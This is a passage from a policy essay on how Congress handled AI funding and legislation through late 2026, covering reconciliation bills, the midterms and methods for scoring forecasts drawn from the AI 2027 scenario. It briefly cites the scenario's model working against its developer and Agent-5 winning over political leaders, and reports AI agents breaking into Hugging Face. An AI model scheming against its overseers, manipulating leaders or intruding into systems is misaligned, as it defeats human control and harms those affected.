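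All $46 billion was mandatory money, part of $350 billion that the department assumed Congress would pass in a later reconciliation bill. Officials told MeriTalk in April that they had chosen this route for priorities that needed speed, flexibility and one-time surges of spending. A year earlier, the department had counted on $113.3 billion in mandatory funds for fiscal 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview*, and the 2025 budget law provided about $153 billion over two years. Senators struck the moratorium on state AI laws from that legislation, but it included $150 million for the Energy Department's work on scientific AI models.

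In the second attempt, in July 2026, House Republicans offered $60 billion for defense in a new reconciliation plan, and the House adopted the $95 billion budget resolution behind it by two votes (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill*). The priorities had also shifted. *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars* (McDaniel, 2026) described the resolution as a way to pay for the Iran war and parts of Trump's election overhaul. The Senate didn't vote on a budget resolution before the midterms.

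On November 12 Trump told Senate Republicans to pass the full $350 billion immediately, before Democrats took control of Congress. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, saw no path for it, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. Democrats couldn't block a reconciliation bill on their own, but Thune said the Pentagon still had to "persuade enough Republicans to get to 50", CBS News reported on November 18 in *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*. By the next day Senate Republicans had largely given up, and many didn't want to spend their last weeks in power adding to the national debt, according to Santaliz's *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (2026).

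The Senate Appropriations Committee had meanwhile moved nearly $69 billion of the request into the regular defense spending bill to save that part of it, and House appropriators had called the administration's reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated". The Senate bill included $47.2 billion for munitions, $9.4 billion for missile defense and $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone defenses, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* mentions no money for the AI arsenal. The war had emptied the munitions stocks, and members could see that shortage more easily than a future shortage of government-owned chips.

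Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that Thune took the first procedural step toward a package built around a continuing resolution on December 3. Government funding was due to run out on December 11. He hoped to add the defense authorization act (NDAA) and a farm bill. The NDAA could authorize the Pentagon to spend on AI, but a continuing resolution would not normally fund a new program, so the arsenal had no money and no obvious way to get any that year.

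### Orders and drafts without money

Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on measuring models' cyber abilities, also directed agencies to set up a clearinghouse for information on AI-related security flaws. The order relies on existing appropriations rather than new money, and the Treasury, which helps lead the clearinghouse, requested no dedicated funds for it for fiscal 2027, according to the legislative news service Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

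The emergency supplemental of June 24 was an obvious chance to fund the AI software required by the June order and by a national security memorandum issued three days after it, but Lackey found no dedicated money for that software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no detail on what it would buy. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military and could profit from the separate budget line he wants, but his explanation of how the Pentagon buys such software is still useful. Most of the money comes from the accounts that also pay for training and maintenance, so a war can leave less for AI even while the President is ordering more of it.

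Emergency appropriations usually start with a request from the President, and in 2026 the White House wanted agencies to absorb the cost of its AI policy. It is therefore hard to blame Congress for not approving money that nobody requested.

The proposed funding for the federal AI standards center, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is much smaller. The center would license the organizations that audit frontier developers. Axios reported that the draft of the Great American AI Act would appropriate $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) states that the sums "are authorized to be appropriated", so Congress would still have to approve the money each year in its spending bills.

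A less noticed clause, which might matter more, would let the center charge fees to auditors and large frontier developers and spend the proceeds without further appropriation. The fees would protect the center from a budget deadlock but would also make it depend on the companies it helps to oversee. The draft limits the fees to the center's costs.

The table sets these AI measures beside the earlier cases, with the position as of early December 2026.

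| Measure | Kind of money | Sum | Time taken or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency act of September 2001 | Emergency appropriation | $40 billion | Law 7 days after the attacks |
| Financial rescue, 2008 | Mandatory, under emergency authority | $700 billion | Law 18 days after Lehman failed |
| CARES Act, 2020 | Mostly mandatory spending, loans and tax relief | About $2.2 trillion | Law 14 days after the emergency declaration |
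| CHIPS money, 2020–2022 | Authorization, then appropriation | $52.7 billion | 26 months from first bill to money |
| Senate roadmap target, 2024 | Regular appropriations with an emergency top-up | $32 billion a year | Never reached |
| Pentagon AI arsenal, fiscal 2027 | Mandatory, through reconciliation | $46 billion | Requested in April 2026; no money |
| AI standards center, fiscal 2027–2029 | Authorization, plus fees | $100 million a year | In a discussion draft |
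| Executive Order 14409 | Existing appropriations | No new money | In force since June 2026 |

### Public money next to private money

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, by the Financial Times' count. Much of that is for AI data centers, but some is for things like Amazon's warehouses. At that rate, the four companies' spending would match the Pentagon's $46 billion in about 23 days, the roadmap's $32 billion in 16 days, and the standards center's yearly $100 million in a little over an hour.

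A scenario about how fast companies build AI therefore doesn't need a vote in Congress. OpenBrain can pay for its own data centers, as its real counterparts do. The trillions in Aschenbrenner's scenario are necessary only if the government takes over the building, because the four companies would pass $1 trillion in about 17 months at their 2026 pace. Private spending on this scale also weakens the case for public money, since it is hard to argue that AI development will stall without a federal appropriation when the companies already spend more than Congress has ever offered them.

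The comparison is less useful for activities that companies have little reason to fund. No firm will support workers it didn't employ, and a developer that pays for its own evaluators can limit what they see. Supporting workers is expensive. The first round of checks in 2020 cost about $290 billion, close to five months of the four companies' capital spending. Evaluation costs much less, and the $1.5 billion in the AI Futures Project's scenario would fund the standards center for 15 years at the proposed rate. Of all the sums in the scenarios, this is the easiest to imagine Congress approving. In the story, though, Congress only authorizes the money, and the NSF's experience suggests that researchers might receive much less.

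### The kind of emergency that brings money

The fast votes followed shocks that members could date to a day or a week and that threatened people in nearly every district. The President also wanted the money each time, and officials could send it through existing systems, such as tax records, state unemployment offices and contracts with banks and airlines. AI could produce a shock like this, but the scenarios vary in how closely they match these conditions.

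*AI 2027* is the hardest scenario to defend, because its Congress pays displaced workers when unemployment has barely risen. Congress has acted that early before, passing the CARES Act when the latest published unemployment rate was 3.5%. But members didn't need the statistics in March 2020, because governors were ordering businesses to close and everyone knew why people were losing their jobs. AI layoffs would more likely come company by company, with economists and executives arguing over how many were due to AI, which is more like the chip shortage. The payments become plausible if many employers cut the same kinds of jobs within a few weeks, or if lawmakers expect them to.

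The Citrini memo depicts a market crash and mass unemployment, conditions in which Congress has spent heavily before. The 2008 precedent suggests that one chamber would reject a first bill, markets would panic, and Congress would then pass a large bill amid anger at the recipients. A rescue for AI companies would be harder to pass than checks for households, especially after the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout in 2025.

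The nearest precedent for Aschenbrenner's project is probably a war or a frightening advance by China. The Iran request shows that a war isn't enough if one party opposes it. Secrecy could help, as it did with the Manhattan Project, which Congress funded while only a few of its leaders knew what the money was for. But that project cost about $2 billion over several years, which the War Department could hide in a wartime budget. Trillions would be impossible to hide, so members would have to defend the spending in public.

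An accident like the scenario's hospital deaths would probably bring rules or an investigation before large sums, because Congress can't fix a faulty model by spending money. Money would come first if the accident cut off people's incomes, for example by shutting down payment systems or a major industry for weeks. The relevant precedent would then be March 2020, when the President declared an emergency and the first relief payments reached bank accounts about a month later. In *AI 2027*, roughly the same amount of time passes between the leaked memo and the Defense Production Act order that merges the companies.

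## The Congress of 2027 and how to score forecasts about it

*AI 2027* dates the leaked memo and the subpoenas to October 2027, and in the AI Futures Project's later scenario Congress passes its law in May or June of the same year. Both would happen during the 120th Congress, which convenes on January 3, 2027. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they couldn't know which party would control that Congress.

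### The vote in November 2026

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, 2026. They flipped nine Republican Senate seats, their largest midterm gain there since 1958, and will have a 56–44 majority, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats* (2026). They had won at least 258 House seats by November 22, according to Associated Press' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026) later put the total at 259 or more. If all Democrats vote together, they will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto.

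AI played some part in the Democrats' midterm win. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, including an outright ban in Ohio. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* draws on an August survey of 1,000 adults, in which people who opposed data centers were likelier to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party and ideology. That is a correlation, and it concerns data centers more than AI models. Asked to explain their opposition, 28% mentioned the environment and 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

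Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) counted 13 AI "boosters" among the first 15 House Republicans to lose. But Republicans in Congress leaned toward data centers as a group, so a wave against the party would have beaten boosters whatever voters thought of AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a tech-funded centrist group, warned against confusing an anti-Trump wave with an anti-tech mandate. He has an interest in saying so, but he is probably right that the result doesn't clearly show what voters want Congress to do about frontier models. Newsweek's scorecard partly supports him, since the two parties' average positions on AI safety and regulation were close and only data centers divided them.

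The election also tested whether the industry's money could frighten candidates. AI-focused political committees had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that opposes freezing state laws without adequate federal safeguards, while OpenAI's president helped fund that group's main rival. Molly White, an independent researcher, thought the spending was mostly a warning to other candidates, because the winning side could use its victories as a threat. Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million in AI money and lost to a challenger whose ads called her "Data Center Darline". The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, and Abdul El-Sayed, who wants a full pause on the most powerful systems.

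### Who takes over the committees

House Democrats nominated Hakeem Jeffries for Speaker on November 18. From January he will decide whether the House votes on an AI bill, which removes the obstacle 107 Democrats faced in September, when the Speaker wouldn't cancel the recess.

The committee chairs change too. Robert Garcia will chair House Oversight, Jamie Raskin House Judiciary and Sheldon Whitehouse Senate Judiciary, according to The National Law Review's *Preparing for Congressional Oversight in the 120th Congress*. Mark Warner may chair Senate Intelligence. Frank Pallone is next in line to chair House Energy and Commerce, which had the FRONTIER Act, because he is its senior Democrat.

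These people can compel answers, and several say they will. "AI company CEOs should be called to testify under oath," Greg Casar said after the vote. Senator Ed Markey told tech executives they would have to plant new forests to replace the paper. The National Law Review notes that if the administration resists, investigators may turn to companies and private citizens, for whom refusing is riskier. Investigators would then subpoena an AI developer partly because it is an easier target than the White House.

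It is unclear whether frontier safety will be a high priority. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what members had said they would investigate. Its tracker has six entries dated November 24 to December 1. Four concern Nvidia and Jensen Huang, one concerns Google's dealings with schools, and one concerns technology contractors for the Department of Homeland Security. None is about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Huang's return to Nvidia dominated that week, so it isn't a fair sample, but it does show how quickly a newer scandal can displace an older one.

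On legislation, Democrats have many proposals and no agreed bill. Crowell & Moring list, among others:

- a bill from Ro Khanna to prohibit models capable of improving themselves until federal guardrails exist, with criminal penalties for company employees who deploy unauthorized systems
- a Warner bill under which the federal standards institute would lead the testing of AI models
- two bills, one from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and one from Lori Trahan, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents
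- a framework from Maria Cantwell that would make developers promptly report any loss of control over an agent
- a Warner fund for retraining workers, paid for with revenue tied to the depreciation of data centers

Lawmakers hadn't settled the question of preemption by December 4 either, according to AP.

### The lame-duck session

The outgoing Congress passed a law that directly affects AI. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It also makes data centers pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. The Senate passed it 62–33 and the House 249–176, with most Democrats opposed, as Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reported. Trump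 signed it on December 3.

So Congress can put a binding duty on the AI industry and get this President to sign it, though this duty concerns electricity bills and was attached to something he badly wanted. The duty may also be narrowed. On the day of the signing, the Senate passed a follow-up by unanimous consent that would exempt data centers mainly providing internet access or communications services. *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* (Johnson 2026), a post on the climate politics blog Hill Heat, quotes an analysis by the environmental law group Earthjustice. Earthjustice thinks the exemption could cover cloud companies and chatbots but says the effect isn't certain. Both it and the blog campaign on these issues. The House was likely to vote on the follow-up on December 8.

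The chip bills were pending with the defense bill. Eastland reported that the package's version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. A companion measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A coming change of control can speed up one bill and stall another in the same month. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the coming change gave Republican leaders an incentive to write their own terms into law first. Some Democrats wanted to wait for their majority before acting on the permitting bill.

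### What the President would sign

Before the election, Trump said he would veto everything a Democratic Congress sent him. Afterward he told the *New York Times*, "I have total veto power, so they have to come to us", according to Boston 25 News' *Election 2026* (2026). On November 20 he said he might work with Democrats on healthcare. His position on AI is firmer. He favors "self-policing". According to The Standard, Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models.

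The permitting law complicates this. The Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects* described it as a rare case of Trump choosing to work with Democrats. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats align their AI proposals with the framework the White House published in March, which covers children, electricity costs, copyright, censorship and education, but not catastrophic risk. Trump might therefore sign a bill that follows the framework but includes no rules for frontier AI.

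### The opposition party in *AI 2027*

In the scenario, the legislators who most want AI stopped in October 2027 are found "especially in the opposition party". When the scenario came out, opposition members could do little besides write letters. They will now run every committee, so subpoenas to administration officials will become close to routine.

It is also harder to believe now that the investigation would vanish from the story. Real Democratic chairs would have fourteen months of subpoena power left, a presidential election approaching, and an all-Republican arrangement to attack. They would also be writing that year's defense and spending bills, and could try to bar the Pentagon from funding the contract that the committee depends on. Trump could veto such a bill, but that would delay the Pentagon's money. In the race ending, the leaders whom Agent-5 wins over would include a Democratic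 Speaker with little reason to help the President.

The case for gridlock changes but remains nearly as strong. In 2027 a frontier bill could plausibly pass the House and then fail because of a filibuster or a veto, which would be far better evidence of gridlock than the earlier frontier bills provide. Depictions of hearings that lead to no law become more plausible, since a majority that can't override a veto will investigate instead. The assumption that Congress only writes letters looks weakest. Emergency funding may or may not pass, because Democrats can now hold up the President's requests as well as approve their own.

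The special economic zones forecast for 2028 look more plausible than they did after the 99–1 vote, because Congress apparently finds it easier to loosen federal rules than to override state ones. The permitting law shortens the time for challenging projects on environmental grounds and limits who may sue, and 46 House Democrats voted for it.

### Three scenario sentences as questions

A sentence in a scenario can be scored as a forecast once it has a closing date and a rule for deciding whether it came true. The rule has to settle ambiguous cases in advance, because by the closing date people will have taken sides.

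| Scenario sentence, in short | Question | Closing date | Rule | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress can't stop OpenBrain (*AI 2027*, February 2027) | Will the US enact a frontier law? | October 1, 2027 | Yes if a new statute makes private developers of the largest models test, report, accept audits or seek permission on safety grounds. Chip, data-center, research and voluntary measures don't count. | Unconditional |
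| Congress subpoenas officials, executives and safety staff (*AI 2027*, October 2027) | If the press publishes an internal document in which a frontier developer's staff warn that a model may be working against the company, will a congressional committee issue a subpoena about it within 31 days? | Publication by December 31, 2027 | Yes if the committee or a recipient confirms a subpoena. Letters and threats don't count. Void if no such document appears. | Conditional |
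| Congress pays displaced workers (*AI 2027*, slowdown ending, late 2027) | Will Congress fund payments to people who lose work to AI? | December 31, 2027 | Yes if a law provides at least $1 billion in direct payments and ties eligibility to AI or automation. An authorization alone doesn't count. | Unconditional |

Each rule has a drawback. A "yes" to the question about a frontier law wouldn't fully refute the scenario's claim, because in the AI Futures Project's later story the law passes and the companies keep racing. The subpoena rule doesn't count threats, though a threat was enough to bring Huang in. A reader who cares about results might ask instead whether an executive testifies under oath. The payments rule would score a general stimulus as "no" even if AI layoffs had prompted it.

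Current evidence supports a probability above 50% for the subpoena question, given who chairs the committees. It supports a few percent for the payments question, because no bill in the record that proposed such payments was close to a vote.

Forecasters commonly use the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who gives a frontier law a 12% chance of passing scores 0.014 if none passes and 0.774 if one does. Someone who gives it 30% scores 0.09 or 0.49. It takes a few dozen questions to show which of them is the better forecaster. Scenarios usually attach no probability to a scene, so readers can score it only as a yes or a no unless they ask the authors for one.

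### Conditions and details

If no memo leaks, the subpoena question is void, and the authors earn neither blame nor credit. An unconditional forecast has to fold in the chance that the condition never arises:

P(law) = P(accident) × P(law if accident) + P(no accident) × P(law if no accident)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a deadly AI accident has a 20% chance of happening in 2027, and that Congress has a 35% chance of enacting a frontier law that year if one happens and an 8% chance if not. The overall chance of a law is then 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.8 × 0.08, or 13.4%. Someone can therefore find the hospital scene quite believable and still think a law is very unlikely. People who argue over whether Congress "would act" are often talking about different parts of this calculation.

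Adding detail to a forecast cannot raise its probability, because every world in which Congress passes a law requiring companies to hand their model weights to the Department of Energy is also one in which it passes a law. The later scenario specifies the department, the weights requirement, $1.5 billion for research and the two months in which it all happens. Actual bills give the job to four different departments, one of which doesn't exist yet. If a frontier AI law has a 15% chance of passing in 2027, the Energy Department a 40% chance of getting the job, a weights requirement 30%, and the research money in the same bill 50%, each assuming the earlier details hold, the combined probability is 0.9%. That figure doesn't account for the month in which the law passes.

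Each added detail makes a scene less likely to come true in full, but readers tend to feel the reverse because details make a story easier to picture. The fair way to grade the scene is to score its parts separately. If a law gave the job to Commerce, the forecast would be right about the law and wrong about the department.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the 2025 portion of *AI 2027*. It estimated that progress on measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and it judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. The project was grading its own work, though it did find that progress was slower than it had predicted.

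The exercise couldn't test any claim about Congress, because the story doesn't mention Congress until February 2027. The story's political forecasts therefore have no track record yet, and accurate predictions about coding agents would not show that it can predict what committee chairs will do.

The technical grade affects how to date the political questions. *AI 2027* puts the leak 30 months after its publication. At 65% of that pace, the same events would take 46 months and the leak would come around February 2029, under a new President and a different Congress. This calculation is rough, since a grade for 2025 may not hold for later years. It is still a reason to write two versions of each question, one tied to the calendar and one tied to the event, like the 31-day window in the table. With only the calendar version, the scenario's political forecasts would lose points because its technical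 forecasts were too early.

### A base rate for a frontier law

Congress enacted no frontier AI law in the nearly 43 months between Sam Altman's Senate testimony of May 16, 2023 and early December 2026. Such a law could still pass, and there is a standard way to estimate its probability from this record.

Assume that frontier laws arrive at random at a constant but unknown monthly rate, λ (a Poisson process). The chance of seeing none in 43 months is then e^(−43λ). Before looking at the record, give each possible rate a weight proportional to 1/√λ. This is the Jeffreys prior, a conventional choice for someone who knows little about a rate. Multiplying the two and averaging over every value of λ gives the chance of at least one law in the next *t* months:

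P = 1 − √(43 / (43 + *t*))

- For three months: 1 − √(43/46) = 1 − 0.967 = 3.3%
- For twelve months: 1 − √(43/55) = 1 − 0.884 = 11.6%

The estimate depends on the prior and the starting date. A flat prior, which treats every rate as equally likely beforehand, gives 21.8% for twelve months. Starting the count in late September 2025, when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their full bill, leaves only 14 months of failure and yields 26.6% under the Jeffreys prior. A later start discards evidence and makes the estimate depend mostly on the prior, though someone could defend the September date by arguing that Congress can't reject a bill nobody has drafted.

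Congress doesn't legislate at a constant rate either. The next three months cover the end of one Congress and the first weeks of another. In the first period, the only AI measures in the defense bill that leaders are known to have agreed on concern chips, and in the second, committees are still organizing. For these three months, 1% is a better estimate than 3.3%. The twelve-month window is different because it probably includes the next defense bill, in December 2027. The October deadline in the table falls before that bill, so its ten-month figure of 9.9% is also too high.

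There are good reasons to go above 11.6% for the year. Most of the 43 months passed before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems or OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules. In September, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". There is also a precedent for such deals. Democrats last took both chambers from a Republican President's party in 2006. Within a year, George W. Bush had signed tougher fuel economy standards for cars and a higher minimum wage, which Democrats had attached to money for the Iraq war. Trump still wants money for a war with Iran, so a similar bargain may be possible.

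The reasons to expect Congress not to act are about as good. Bush himself had asked for better fuel economy, whereas Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Neither the July break-in nor the September panic led to a law. Voters' anger was largely about data centers, and Congress has just passed something it can point to. Democrats disagree over whether to audit frontier developers or stop them, and some may prefer campaigning on the issue in 2028 to accepting a weak law in 2027. California, New York and Illinois now have their own laws, so they have less to gain from a federal one than they did in 2023.

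The chance that a frontier AI bill becomes law is the chance that it reaches the President multiplied by the chance that he then signs it or Congress overrides his veto. If the chance of a bill reaching him by early December 2027 is 35 to 40%, far higher than in any year so far, and the second chance is about 35%, the result is 12 to 14%, barely above the base rate. Someone who thinks Trump would sign a bill that also preempted state laws should estimate 20% or more, because the result now depends most on whether he vetoes the bill. A deadly accident would change both probabilities.
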